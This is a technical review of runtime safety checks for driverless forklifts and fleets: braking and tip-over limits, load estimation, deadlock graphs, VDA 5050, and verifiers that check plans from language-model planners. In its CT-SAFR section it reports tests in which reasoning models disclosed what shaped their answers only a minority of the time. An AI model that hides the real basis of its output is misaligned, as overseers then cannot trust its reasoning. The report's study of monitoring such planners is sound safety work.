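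The formula also accounts for fork movement. If the forks accelerate upwards at 1 m/s² while the vehicle brakes, the load presses down harder in front of the axle, and the braking limit falls from 0.89 to 0.78 m/s². A descending load that slows at the same rate has the same effect. *Contributions to Theortical and Experimental Study of the Dynamic Stability* (Popescu, Nastase and Csatlos) lists accelerating the forks upwards and braking on a downhill slope among the most difficult situations for a forklift. A stability check therefore needs a trajectory that includes the forks as well as the wheels.

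In some conditions, a forklift is more likely to roll over as it straightens out of a turn than in the steady part of the turn, according to *Development of theoretical model for simulating FLT overturn*, a modelling study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. Forklifts steer with their rear wheels, which briefly follow a tighter curve as the truck straightens out. If the example forklift also speeds up at 0.5 m/s² as it leaves the curve, its ZMP moves back towards the narrow end of the triangle, and the limit on sideways acceleration drops from 1.93 to 1.77 m/s². The verifier therefore has to test every point of the trajectory, including the exit from the turn.

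### When the fallback is the hazard

Suppose the forklift is driving at 1.5 m/s with its load raised, and a person is 3 metres ahead. The plan is to hold this speed. It passes the collision check, which requires a gap of 2.77 metres, assuming the forklift brakes at 1.5 m/s². It also passes the stability check because it contains no braking or turning. A tenth of a second later, the person has started walking towards the forklift and the gap is 2.69 metres. The collision check now fails and the forklift brakes at 1.5 m/s², which tips it over towards the person. If it brakes at 0.89 m/s² instead, it stays upright but is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when it hits the person, who has kept walking.

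By then there is no safe option left. Both checks gave correct answers, but neither had tested whether the forklift would stay upright during the fallback. The verifier therefore has to work out first how hard the vehicle may brake with its present load, and then use that figure as *b* in the stopping rule:

| Speed | Rack, load low (1.5 m/s²) | Rack, load raised (0.89 m/s²) | Walking person, load low | Walking person, load raised |
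|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.61 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.44 m | 1.30 m | 2.04 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.95 m | 1.50 m | 2.77 m | 4.45 m |

At full speed, the required distance to a person grows by 1.68 metres. The laser scanner also needs a longer protective field, 1.81 metres instead of 1.30, so the safety controller needs the fork height to select the right field.

The planner can avoid most of the extra stopping distance by reducing speed or by lowering the load before the forklift sets off. At 1.0 m/s with the load raised, the forklift needs 2.77 metres to stop, the same as at 1.5 m/s with the load down. Braking at 1.5 m/s² keeps all wheels on the floor once the combined centre of gravity is below 1.31 metres.

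These distances assume that the vehicle brakes at exactly 0.89 m/s², but real brakes vary. The collision check has to set *b* to the weakest braking the vehicle might deliver, and the stability check has to use the strongest. If the controller can only keep the braking rate between 0.70 and 0.89 m/s², the stopping rule has to use 0.70, and the distance to a person grows to 5.57 metres. If an emergency stop clamps the brakes shut, the strongest braking depends on the tyres and the floor and may be well above 1.5 m/s². Ordinary brake tests may not cover this case. ASN's *Powered industrial trucks and tractors*, a brake standard in the catalogue of Senegal's standards body, excludes the braking systems that act when someone presses the emergency switch or the control system shuts down.

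Walking robots have a more extreme version of the problem. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a safety system at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes between workstations. A light curtain and an emergency stop fed a safety controller, which sent a stop signal to the robot by radio. They could assess everything up to that signal by established methods. But the usual last step, cutting the power, would make a walking robot fall. The robot has to keep balancing to stop safely, and the software that balances it runs on a computer that isn't safety-rated.

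Ding and colleagues count automated guided vehicles among the machines that reach a safe state when they lose power. This is true of a forklift with a raised load only once it is standing still on a level floor. Stopping from full speed takes about 1.7 seconds of controlled braking, and whatever controls the brakes during that time has to be as reliable as the rest of the safety system.

### What the verifier has to know about the load

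The limit of 0.89 m/s² depends on figures that change with every pallet. If the verifier uses the values from the example and one of them is wrong, the real limit is lower:

| What is different in reality | Real braking limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 m/s² |
| The load is 50 cm higher | 0.84 m/s² |
| The load's centre of gravity is 10 cm farther forward | 0.78 m/s² |
| The floor slopes down by 2% | 0.70 m/s² |
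| The load weighs 1,200 kg instead of 1,000 kg | 0.59 m/s² |
| All four together | 0.25 m/s² |

If a load is 20% heavier than assumed, the braking limit falls by a third, because the extra mass moves the centre of gravity forwards and upwards. The warehouse database may list the wrong weight for a pallet, so the vehicle should measure it. The hydraulic pressure in the lifting cylinder gives an estimate. *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) uses pressure feedback on a full-size autonomous forklift for construction sites, though to detect contact with the forks rather than to estimate weight.

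Load cells at the wheels can also show how far forward the load is. When the vehicle is standing still on a level floor, they can't show the height of the combined centre of gravity of vehicle and load, because that height doesn't affect the weight on each wheel. A sensor on the mast measures the height of the forks, but this doesn't give the height of the load's centre of gravity, since a tall pallet may be heavier at the top than at the bottom. The vehicle can find the height of the combined centre of gravity by braking gently. Braking at 0.2 m/s² shifts about 120 kg from the example forklift's rear axle to its front axle, and the shift is proportional to that height.

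In *An anti-capsize strategy for industrial vehicles*, Allotta, Pugi and colleagues (2014) tested a method for preventing tip-overs on a small three-wheeled model of an automated guided vehicle. The vehicle estimated its centre of mass from load cells while stationary and refined the estimate once it was moving. It used accelerometers and gyroscopes to determine the slope of the floor. To prevent a tip-over, the controller slowed the vehicle but kept it on its assigned path. The team describes these preliminary tests as showing that the approach works.

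Grip is harder to measure because a tyre's limit only becomes apparent when it is close to sliding. With the load raised, the example forklift tips before it slides on any floor with a coefficient of friction above 0.09, which is practically every usable floor. Oil that limits braking to 0.75 m/s² would keep the forklift upright but make it stop late. A verifier that can't measure grip should therefore assume a slippery floor when it checks for collisions and a dry one when it checks for tipping.

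Even with many sensors, the estimate can be off. Al Bassit, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *Instrumentation and field tests to evaluate a rollover risk estimator*, worked with a crop sprayer that weighs between 11.8 and 17 tonnes, depending on how full its tank is, and carries a movable boom 36 metres wide. They estimated its load transfer ratio, which for tipping sideways is

LTR = (*F*<sub>left</sub> − *F*<sub>right</sub>)/(*F*<sub>left</sub> + *F*<sub>right</sub>)

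where the two forces are those between the ground and the wheels on each side. A value of 0 means the weight is evenly balanced, and at +1 or −1 the wheels on one side have left the ground. The same ratio for the front and rear wheels describes tipping forwards or backwards.

The algorithm estimated the forces on the sprayer's wheels from its speed, steering, turning rate and tilt, and from the position of the boom. Al Bassit and colleagues compared these estimates with forces measured by strain gauges, 16 on each wheel beam. They recorded 50 drives on asphalt and on sloping fields. The estimates rose and fell with the measurements but were offset from them. Imprecise vehicle data may be one reason, since repeated measurements of the centre of gravity's height had varied so much that the researchers used only some of them.

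An offset in the estimated front-to-rear ratio matters more for a verifier than for a driver who only needs a warning. The example forklift has a ratio of 0.73 when it is parked with its load raised, and its rear wheels lift when the ratio reaches 1. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, the verifier overestimates the braking limit by 0.33 m/s², more than a third of the true limit.

### What a tilting platform can test

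Manufacturers test stability by parking a loaded forklift on a platform and slowly tilting the platform. On a slope of *s*, gravity pulls the vehicle sideways or forwards about as strongly as an acceleration of *g* × *s* would. The example forklift with its raised load would tip at a slope of 9.1%. Passing a test at 5% would justify braking at 0.49 m/s² with that load at that height.

The European Commission's *Commission Directive 89/240/EEC* (1989), which expired in 1995, describes the procedure. Testers lock the wheels, secure a test load of the rated weight and tilt the platform to a set slope. The forklift passes if it doesn't overturn, though one load wheel may leave the platform in sideways tests. In one test for reach trucks, which can move their load back between the front wheels, the slope is (15 + 1.1*v*)%, up to 40%, where *v* is the truck's top speed in km/h. A truck as fast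 as the example vehicle would have to withstand a slope of about 21%, equivalent to an acceleration of 2.1 m/s².

The travelling tests are done with the forks 30 centimetres above the platform, and the raised-load tests represent stacking at a rack. The directive also assumes a smooth, level floor and a roughly centred load. A verifier has to enforce these conditions at runtime, because a planner could still send a forklift that passed the tests down a ramp with its forks raised.

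Today's tilt tests are in the ISO 22915 series, which covers trucks with and without drivers. A European driving test for sideways stability applies to forklifts with a seated driver and a capacity of up to 5 tonnes, on level ground with the forks in the travelling position (BSI, 2014). It leaves out driverless forklifts and raised loads. In *Considering dynamic effects to evaluate better forklift truck stability*, Rebelle, Klingler and Poirot found that speed, the position of the centre of gravity and certain tyre properties most influenced the result of the new test procedure. A tilt test on new tyres can't account for tyre wear.

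A bending mast makes simple formulas too optimistic. Gardella and Martini (2020), in *Multibody Models and Simulations to Assess the Stability of Counterbalance Forklift Trucks*, studied a Toyota forklift that lifts 1.8 tonnes to 5.5 metres. For safety, testers usually stop tilting before the forklift tips, so they have to extrapolate the limit from the forces on the wheels. Gardella and Martini compared these limits with two calculations:

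| Test with the load at full height | Error of the simple formula | Error of the detailed computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 8.3% too high | 3.5% too high |
| Turning | 47.0% too high | 18.7% too high |

The simple formula for turning allowed for soft tyres but not for the mast bending and twisting. If a verifier made the same error with the example forklift, the real sideways limit would be 1.31 m/s² instead of 1.93, and the tightest safe curve at full speed would have a radius of about 1.7 metres instead of 1.2. The detailed model was unfinished and still treated the mast as rigid, although the researchers had corrected the load's position.

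A slow tilt test also doesn't show the effect of a sudden force. Pinelli and colleagues lifted a 500 kg steel block on a forklift and quickly released it, and the mast swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second. A lightly damped structure under a sudden steady force first swings to almost twice its final deflection, so abrupt braking can tip a forklift at a deceleration that it would withstand if the force built up slowly, as it does on the tilting platform. Increasing the braking force steadily over one full swing (0.4 seconds) largely avoids this, but it lengthens a stop from 1.5 m/s by about 30 centimetres.

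Cranes show the same effect. *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping* (2025) describes tests with the heaviest load that the static load chart allowed for each boom position. The crane turned through 90 degrees at 50%, 75% and 100% of its maximum speed. Above a certain speed it tipped over, because the load swung outwards.

### Evidence from moving machines

Published evidence on stability checks for driverless warehouse forklifts is thin. The most direct work is by Felez and Bermejo (2018), who designed a controller for a driverless counterbalance forklift. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out the first part. In simulation, the controller kept the forklift from tipping forwards and let it complete manoeuvres faster than it did without the controller. This suggests that accounting for the tipping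 limit can save time, because a vehicle that doesn't do so has to stay far below that limit. But the controller chooses the motion itself, so the result doesn't show how well a separate verifier would work.

*Anti-Rollover of the Counterbalanced Forklift Truck Based on Zero-Moment Point* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides a rollover into three stages according to the sideways position of the zero-moment point. In the safe stage, the anti-rollover system does nothing. In the second, a hydraulic cylinder supports the body with a force that the controller adjusts, and in the third, the cylinder applies its maximum force. This prevented the forklift from rolling over in simulated high-speed turns. A verifier could use the same boundaries, without the cylinder, to reject a plan before the vehicle starts the turn.

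Real forklifts have been tested on roads and tracks, but with drivers. In *Driver assistance systems for fork-lift trucks under test*, Rebelle and Gaub compared trucks that reduce their speed in curves, trucks that briefly lock the swinging rear axle, and trucks that do both. They measured stability by the narrowest aisle each truck could negotiate at a given top speed.

Researchers disagree about which quantity to monitor. *Analytic Solutions for Wheeled Mobile Manipulator Supporting Forces* (2022) recommends wheel forces, which gave better results in simulation than the more common indicators based on turning moments. In *Experimental Validation of Terrain Aware Rollover Prediction for Ground Vehicles*, Lapapong (2010) tested the zero moment point (ZMP) on a vehicle in the field, choosing it because other measures can stop showing how severe a rollover is. For instance, the load transfer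 ratio can't exceed 1 once the wheels have lifted. The ZMP also suits a verifier because it can be calculated from a proposed motion, whereas sensors can measure wheel forces only after the motion has begun.

Song and Sharf used the ZMP in this way for a simulated tree-harvesting machine on slopes. They assumed the mass of the load and the shape of the ground were known. Finding the fastest stable motion for the full machine took too long to use during operation, so they simplified the model. Checking a finished motion, however, only requires putting its positions and accelerations into the formula. They also warn that if a planner ignores stability when it chooses a path, there may be no stable way to follow that path. A verifier would then keep rejecting proposals, leaving the forklift stopped in the aisle with its load raised.

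The load can also fall while the vehicle stays upright. *Keep it Upright* (2023) describes a robot arm on a wheeled base that carries a box on a tray. Its controller plans two seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. In simulation, the box slid and tipped over both when the controller ignored balance and when it only kept the tray level. The controller had to limit the forces on the box to keep it on the tray, and the tray then didn't have to be level.

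A forklift can't tilt its forks freely enough to counteract the effect of braking on the load, and it usually has nothing in front of the load to hold it in place. At a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², a pallet slides forwards if the coefficient of friction between it and the forks is below about 0.15. The stability check therefore has to compare the braking rate with two limits, one for the vehicle and one for the load, and the stopping rule has to use the lower limit.

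## Fleets: plans that are safe one by one but not together

Checks on stopping distance, reachable sets and stability cover one vehicle at a time. Two vehicles' plans can each pass all of these checks and still lead to a collision. Comparing the plans with each other helps only as long as both vehicles stay on schedule.

### Two seconds late at a crossing

Suppose vehicles A and B cross at right angles where two aisles meet. Both are like the example vehicle, one metre long and one metre wide, and drive at its top speed. Their paths share one square metre of floor. B is scheduled to reach this square 2.4 seconds after A. A needs 1.33 seconds to drive through it, so the square is empty for about a second before B arrives. Both plans keep clear of the racks, and a comparison of the two trajectories finds no overlap.

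Now A runs two seconds late, which leaves B only 0.4 seconds behind it. The racks hide the vehicles from each other, and each protective field is only 1.5 metres wide. When A enters B's field from the side, B is 0.85 metres from the square but needs 1.05 metres to stop, so it hits the side of A at about 0.8 m/s.

If both vehicles brake a little earlier, they may stop corner to corner, each inside the other's protective field. Neither can then start again until someone moves one of them. Vehicles that wait for each other are deadlocked, and no rule about collisions, speed or stability forbids a deadlock.

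Each vehicle could slow down at every corner in case another one comes out, as it does for hidden pedestrians, but that adds about three seconds per corner. Vehicles can't realistically stick to the schedule either. In the factories that van Duijkeren and colleagues describe, 50 to 200 vehicles carry out tasks of 3 to 20 minutes, and a typical task runs up to five minutes late.

One remedy is to test the schedule against a range of delays before anyone sets off. Ericsson's *AI planning and verification for Industry 4.0* describes a warehouse task for three robots and a person, in which each action takes 10 time units. If every action may run up to 10 units early or late, the person and a robot can try to enter the same spot at once. A model checker, a program that explores every possible course of events, finds such cases and produces rules for when certain robots must wait. It produced 37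 rules for deviations of 10 units, 98 for 20 and 510 for 40, so the method suits small deviations best.

### What traffic costs a well-planned vehicle

*Safety and efficiency management in LGV operated warehouses* (Raineri, Perri and Guarino Lo Bianco, 2019) tests a speed planner for laser-guided vehicles. Technicians usually choose one protective field and one constant speed for each segment of a route. For each point on the segment, the planner instead calculates how far the vehicle could drive before hitting an obstacle just outside the field. It subtracts a safety margin and the distance the vehicle covers before the scanner reacts, then sets a speed that lets the vehicle stop within the remaining distance.

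The researchers placed a cardboard box at seven different positions on one U-shaped curve. With the new planner, the vehicle stopped in time at all seven. When they sped up the usual planner to match the new planner's travel time, the vehicle hit the box at three.

The new planner saved 31% of the driving time over 17 curves in an empty test hall. The researchers then installed it on two of the five vehicles in a working warehouse and compared three months of trips with trips from the year before. The two vehicles saved 8.48% overall, but only 1.33% on a group of routes that crossed the other vehicles' paths at many points and passed through a gate. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of traffic from that of the gates, but a planner that handles one vehicle at a time can do little about either.

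### Releasing the route piece by piece

A fleet controller can avoid depending on the schedule by reserving each section of floor for one vehicle at a time. A vehicle may enter a section of its route only while it holds the reservation for that section. At the crossing, B waits until A has left the shared square, however late A is. If A is on time, A's report that it has left has almost half a second to arrive before B would have to brake.

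In *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, the German automotive industry association (VDA) defines messages that let one controller direct vehicles from different makers. The controller sends a route as a list of points and connections and marks each one as released or not. The released part is called the base, and its last point is the decision point. The rest, called the horizon, is provisional. If no further release arrives, the vehicle must stop at the decision point.

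The controller may change the horizon but never the base. Radio messages can arrive late or not at all, so the controller has to assume that the vehicle has already driven the base. It can try to cancel the order, but VDA considers this unreliable for the same reason.

A typical base is up to 6 metres long, according to van Duijkeren and colleagues. At 1.5 m/s, the example vehicle must start braking 0.90 metres before the end of the base, allowing for one decision cycle. With a 6-metre base, the controller therefore has 3.4 seconds to release more of the route before the vehicle brakes. A longer base leaves more time for slow messages but keeps other vehicles off more of the floor.

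Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, adds rules for vehicles that plan their own paths. These vehicles report their paths to the controller and must request permission before entering certain zones, even if the controller has already released points in those zones.

VDA 5050 is not a safety standard, and it lets whoever builds the controller decide how to resolve deadlocks. Some controllers give each section to the first vehicle to request it. This keeps vehicles apart but can leave them waiting for each other.

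### A graph of who waits for whom

Suppose B instead turns at the crossing into the aisle that A is coming out of, which has room for only one vehicle. A is so late that B reaches the crossing first and reserves it. B then waits for A to leave the aisle, and A waits for B to leave the crossing.

A controller can rule this out in advance with an action dependency graph. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) builds this graph from a joint plan for all vehicles. MAPF stands for multi-agent path finding, the search for such plans. Each node is one action of one vehicle, such as driving into the next section. An arrow from one action to another means that the second may start only when the first is finished. Arrows connect each vehicle's successive actions and also link actions of different vehicles. If vehicle A uses a section before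 vehicle B, an arrow runs from A leaving the section to B entering it. The graph keeps the order of the plan without its times.

If A goes first, the graph for the crossing and the narrow aisle is:

| Action | May start after |
|---|---|
| A1: A drives from the narrow aisle onto the crossing | – |
| A2: A drives off the crossing towards the dock | A1 |
| B1: B drives onto the crossing | A2 |
| B2: B drives off the crossing into the narrow aisle | B1 and A1 |

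If A is late, B1 doesn't start until A has reported A2 as finished.

A verifier has to check that no two vehicles can be in the same section at once and that no group of vehicles can end up waiting for each other in a circle. For every section that two vehicles use, it looks for an arrow from one vehicle leaving the section to the other entering it. To find circles, it repeatedly crosses out any action that isn't waiting for an action still on the list. In the table it can cross out A1, A2, B1 and B2 in turn, so every action will eventually be able to start.

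If B goes first, A1 has to wait for B2, because B must leave the crossing before A enters it. B2 still has to wait for A1, because A must leave the aisle. The verifier can cross out B1 but no other action, so it rejects the plan before either vehicle moves. Finding a good joint plan can be as hard as the warehouseman's problem, but the time this test takes grows only in proportion to the number of actions and arrows.

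Hönig and colleagues give the example of four robots on a two-by-two grid that all move one square around the grid at the same moment. A planner that assumes perfect timing accepts this plan, but real robots can't synchronize their moves that exactly. The graph contains a cycle, so the check rejects the plan.

The guarantee assumes that vehicles stay on their paths, eventually finish every action and report correctly. If A reports that it has left the crossing while its load still extends into it, the controller lets B in, which is a false acceptance.

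Hönig and colleagues, three of whom worked at Amazon Robotics, tested the method in a company simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and eight picking stations. The simulated robots had acceleration limits that the planner ignored. No robots collided, and the stations were in use 24% of the time over 500 seconds, compared with 9% for a simpler method in which every robot waits until all the others have finished their current action. Replanning took 15 seconds on average. During that time the robots carried out a part of the old plan that the controller had committed to, so none stood idle for lack of a plan.

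The team also ran six real robots with six simulated ones for several minutes. They changed one robot's top speed and placed a virtual obstacle in the way, and again there were no collisions. The simpler method also keeps robots apart, so the comparison of 24% with 9% is about throughput. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* likewise argues that dependency graphs give the same robustness guarantees as the reservation tables common in industry. Neither of the team's experiments included false reports or deliberately dropped messages.

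### When a late vehicle stays late

A fixed order passes delays from one vehicle to the next. If a fallen box holds A up for five minutes, B waits five minutes at an empty crossing. Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe a later version of the graph in which the controller can reverse the order of two vehicles if this creates no deadlock. B could then go first if it drives straight over the crossing, but not if it turns into A's aisle.

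The controller can also make a new plan. *Should I Replan?* (2026) uses a graph that records estimated and actual times for each action, and trains a model to recognise when a new plan is worth the effort.

*A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans jointly for vehicles of different sizes in narrow two-way corridors. A separate component, the path allocator, turns the planned steps into motion that remains safe when vehicles run late. The system achieved up to 11% more throughput than the three methods the paper compares it with. It still needs a component that detects and resolves deadlocks, because scanner stops and manual interventions can disrupt any plan.

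Two-way aisles are more flexible than one-way aisles, but they lead to more conflicts and need more elaborate deadlock handling, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), which compares strategies in simulated warehouses.

Deadlocks can also arise because machines have different information about the floor. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) proposes giving authority to whichever machine has better information. This prevented a deadlock in a simulation and again over a VDA 5050 interface, but both runs used the same two-machine scenario.

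### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. The call came at 12:42, and the fire was under control by 02:17. About 800 staff had left the building before the brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported.

Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision of three robots on the grid where they work, and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, gave the same account for Euronews. Other reports mentioned two robots. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) noted that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage.

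It is not publicly known why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a joint check would have prevented the collision. If the controller sent two robots to the same square, a check of the joint plan could have caught the mistake. If a robot wrongly reported that it had left a square, the check would have needed an independent measurement of the robot's position. If a brake failed, the check might have found nothing wrong with the plans.

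After a collision, the controller also has to decide how much of the fleet to stop. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing only the affected area, called a dead zone. Robots already inside stay there. Others that planned to pass through drive round the edge if they are far enough away and the detour doesn't delay them too much. Otherwise they drive into the zone and stop, which would be unsafe if there were a fire there.

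Ogorelysheva and colleagues proved that the robots driving around the zone don't collide if all robots keep a minimum distance from each other. The proof covers robots on a grid outside the zone and assumes that planning and communication take no time. For real vehicles, the controller would have to add distance to allow for both delays.

### On the vehicle or in the fleet controller

The fleet controller has every vehicle's route, so it can find a deadlock in which ten vehicles wait for one another in a circle. But it depends on radio for their positions. A vehicle measures its own speed and detects what is in front of it, but it usually has no information about the plans of vehicles around the corner.

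It therefore makes sense to split the check between the fleet controller and the vehicles. A program in the controller, separate from the planner, tests the graph before the controller releases a section. The verifier on each vehicle accepts a command only if the vehicle can still stop before the decision point, just as it would for a rack. If the controller never releases a section to two vehicles at once, and no vehicle leaves its released sections, the vehicles can't collide with each other, however long they are delayed.

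This doesn't cover people, forklifts with drivers or older vehicles with their own controller, so each vehicle still needs its scanner to detect them. All three share the driving lanes in the factories that van Duijkeren and colleagues describe.

Under VDA 5050, a vehicle that loses its radio link continues to the last released point and stops there. The server that relays the messages detects the broken connection and notifies the controller. Suppose A loses its link just before the crossing, with its route released to the far side. It drives across and stops, but can't report that it has left. The controller has to keep the crossing reserved, so B waits. The controller can't safely free the crossing after a set time, such as ten seconds, because A might have stopped in the middle for a pedestrian.

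If vehicle A's released route ended on the crossing, A would stop there and block both aisles. The controller should therefore release a crossing only if it also releases enough floor beyond the crossing to fit the whole vehicle.

A single lost message can also make a vehicle wait. Vehicles send status messages whenever something relevant changes and at least every 30 seconds, but they don't get confirmation that the messages arrived. If the message that A has left the crossing is lost and nothing else changes, B may have to wait half a minute for the next one.

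Permission to enter a zone can expire. If it expires while a vehicle is inside, the vehicle stops, continues or leaves, depending on the zone's settings. The vehicle is still in the zone when the permission expires, so the controller can't treat the floor as free. The same applies when the controller withdraws a permission, because VDA requires it to treat the permission as valid until the vehicle confirms the withdrawal. If the radio is down, no confirmation arrives, and the zone has to stay closed until the link returns or someone checks the floor.

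## Language-model planners behind a verifier

A fleet controller normally receives orders in a fixed format. If a language model is the planner, a supervisor could instead type "Take pallet 14 to dock 3, and stay out of aisle 6 while the cleaners are there", and the model would turn the sentence into a plan.

The vehicle still needs a verifier to check each plan before carrying it out, but plans from a language model are less predictable. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different plan each time. Its errors are also hard to list in advance. *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) gives the example of a model that notes a worker in zone B and then plans to drive through that zone at high speed. When the verifier rejects a plan, the system usually asks the model for another one.

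Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, gave 200 planning problems with safety rules to two large models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and had them answer without first reasoning in writing. Only 26.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 31.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's passed a formal check. Most of the failed plans included a step that was impossible at that point, such as picking up a block with another block on top of it.

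### From a sentence to a motion command

For the order above, the model might write a list of steps: drive to rack 7, lift pallet 14, lower the forks to travelling height, drive to dock 3, set the pallet down. A parser turns each step into a formal action from a fixed list. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, the vehicle must be standing in front of pallet 14 to lift it.

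A verifier then goes through the list and updates a symbolic record of where everything is. The one that Xu and colleagues use applies its tests in a fixed order, and the first failure decides the verdict:

1. Can the parser read the plan, and do all its actions and objects exist?
2. Are each action's preconditions true when its turn comes?
3. Does the plan obey the safety rules from start to finish?
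4. Does it reach the goal?

An ordinary motion planner supplies the trajectories for a plan that passes, since the plan itself contains none. The checks on stopping distance, people and stability apply to those trajectories.

The language model is also too slow to control the vehicle's motion directly. On a Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a robot, the three compact models that Xu and colleagues tested typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan. The example vehicle covers at least 24 metres in that time at full speed.

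### Four layers in a simulated warehouse

CT-SAFR checks both the model's proposed action and the reasoning it writes down beforehand, known as its chain of thought. Temel divides the check into four layers:

| Layer | What it tests | Time | Unsafe outputs if this layer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the reasoning is well formed and each step follows from the ones before | 12 ms | 5.8% |
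| Physical | Whether the action respects limits on distance, movement and load | 45 ms | 9.2% |
| Semantic | Whether the reasoning fits known facts and repeated attempts agree | 380 ms | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | Nothing automatic: it prepares a summary and warnings for a human operator | 25 ms | 2.4% |

Only the physical layer checks how the robot would affect its surroundings. It uses fixed rules and doesn't depend on the language model. In Temel's example rule, the robot must stay more than 1.5 metres from an active worker and more than 0.8 metres from a stationary one.

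The structural layer checks for circular arguments and unsupported claims. The semantic layer compares the reasoning with a database and the robot's state estimate, then has the model work through the problem five more times. If at least four of the five attempts lead to the same action, the robot may carry it out. If three agree, the robot proceeds slowly with wider safety margins, and if fewer agree, a person decides.

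Temel tested the system on a robot in Gazebo, a simulator, with Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Of the 500 test scenarios, 300 were ordinary tasks, 125 were unusual cases and 75 were designed to provoke errors. Over 1,000 simulated hours, the results were:

| Measure | Without CT-SAFR | With CT-SAFR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 18.3% | 2.4% |
| Near misses | 47 | 6 |
| Emergency stops | 23 | 4 |
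| Human interventions | 156 | 31 |
| Tasks completed | 91.2% | 94.7% |

Temel attributes the rise in completed tasks to catching errors before the robot acts on them, which avoids slow recoveries.

With the physical layer alone, 9.3% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 9.2% when only the other layers were used. The physical check and the reasoning checks therefore each removed about half of the unsafe outputs. With both, only 2.4% of outputs were still unsafe, so they mostly caught different errors. But Temel also counts contradictions and unjustified confidence as unsafe, and these don't always lead to a dangerous movement, so near misses are a better guide to physical risk. At the same rate, a real vehicle running 4,000 hours a year would have 24 near misses.

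The paper's overall detection rate of 96.4% includes the decisions of human operators, who were right in 94% of 50 test cases. Operators responded in 4.7 seconds on average with the summaries, compared with 12.3 seconds without them. The example vehicle covers 7 metres in 4.7 seconds at full speed, so it has to slow down or stop while it waits for the operator's answer.

The physical rule in the example does not account for speed. If a person may walk towards the vehicle, a distance of 1.5 metres is enough only when the vehicle is travelling at about 0.86 m/s or slower.

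The order of the layers is also a problem. In the published procedure, the physical layer checks the action from the model's first attempt. The semantic layer then takes a vote among five new attempts, and the robot carries out the winning action without a second physical check, even if it differs from the action that was checked. On a real vehicle, the physical check should come last.

Agreement between the five attempts is weak evidence because they all come from the same model and the same description of the warehouse. If the description leaves out a worker, all five may route the vehicle through the spot where the worker is standing. The written reasoning isn't a reliable record either. Temel cites tests in which the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 disclosed what had shaped their answers only 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

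### Describing every valid motion

In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes a description of all valid motions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A conventional solver, rather than the model, then picks one of those motions.

The description consists of constraints of the form *g*(*q*, *θ*) ≥ 0, where *q* is a motion and *θ* is a possible state of the scene. Some constraints express the goal, and others express the laws of physics or the robot's limits. To lift a mug by its rim, for example, the robot must satisfy

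2*μN* ≥ *mg*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient between gripper and mug, *N* the gripping force, *m* the mug's mass and, on this side of the formula, *g* the acceleration due to gravity.

The checker represents values that the robot can't measure exactly as ranges, such as 0.32 to 0.40 kg for the mass of a cup. To certify a motion, it has to show that the motion satisfies every constraint for all values in these ranges, even if the robot deviates slightly from its commands. If the example forklift's raised load were known only to weigh between 1,000 and 1,200 kg, the checker would allow braking of at most 0.59 m/s², the limit for a 1,200 kg load.

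The robot carries out only motions that the Lean checker has approved, and the language model cannot send it movement commands directly.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm that had to put a ball into a bowl and then the bowl onto a plate. It completed 13 of 15 attempts, compared with 5 of 15 when GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly. In RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it completed 73.8% of 420 attempts, using only motions with a formal proof. Attempts in which the checker accepted no motion counted as failures, so the 26.2% failure rate doesn't measure how often accepted motions failed.

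The proof covers only the constraints in the description. If the model leaves one out, the checker can't test it, because the software adds none of its own. After a rejection, the model may also change the ranges and constraints, though not the goal. If it narrows the range for a load's weight without new evidence, a motion that failed before may pass even though the load is the same. On a warehouse vehicle, engineers would therefore have to write the constraints on stopping distance and stability themselves and prevent the model from changing them.

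### A reachability gate for two robots

In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) limit the language model to five answers: proceed, avoid and proceed, replan, hold or stop. Their four-legged robot with a camera shared a laboratory floor with a small robot car without one.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, marks the obstacles, the free floor and the goal in the camera image. Software converts these marks into shapes on a floor plan and enlarges the obstacles. The language model then picks one of the five answers. Finally, the gate computes each robot's reachable set for the next 1.5 seconds. It approves a command only if the set avoids every obstacle, stays on the free floor and doesn't overlap the other robot's set.

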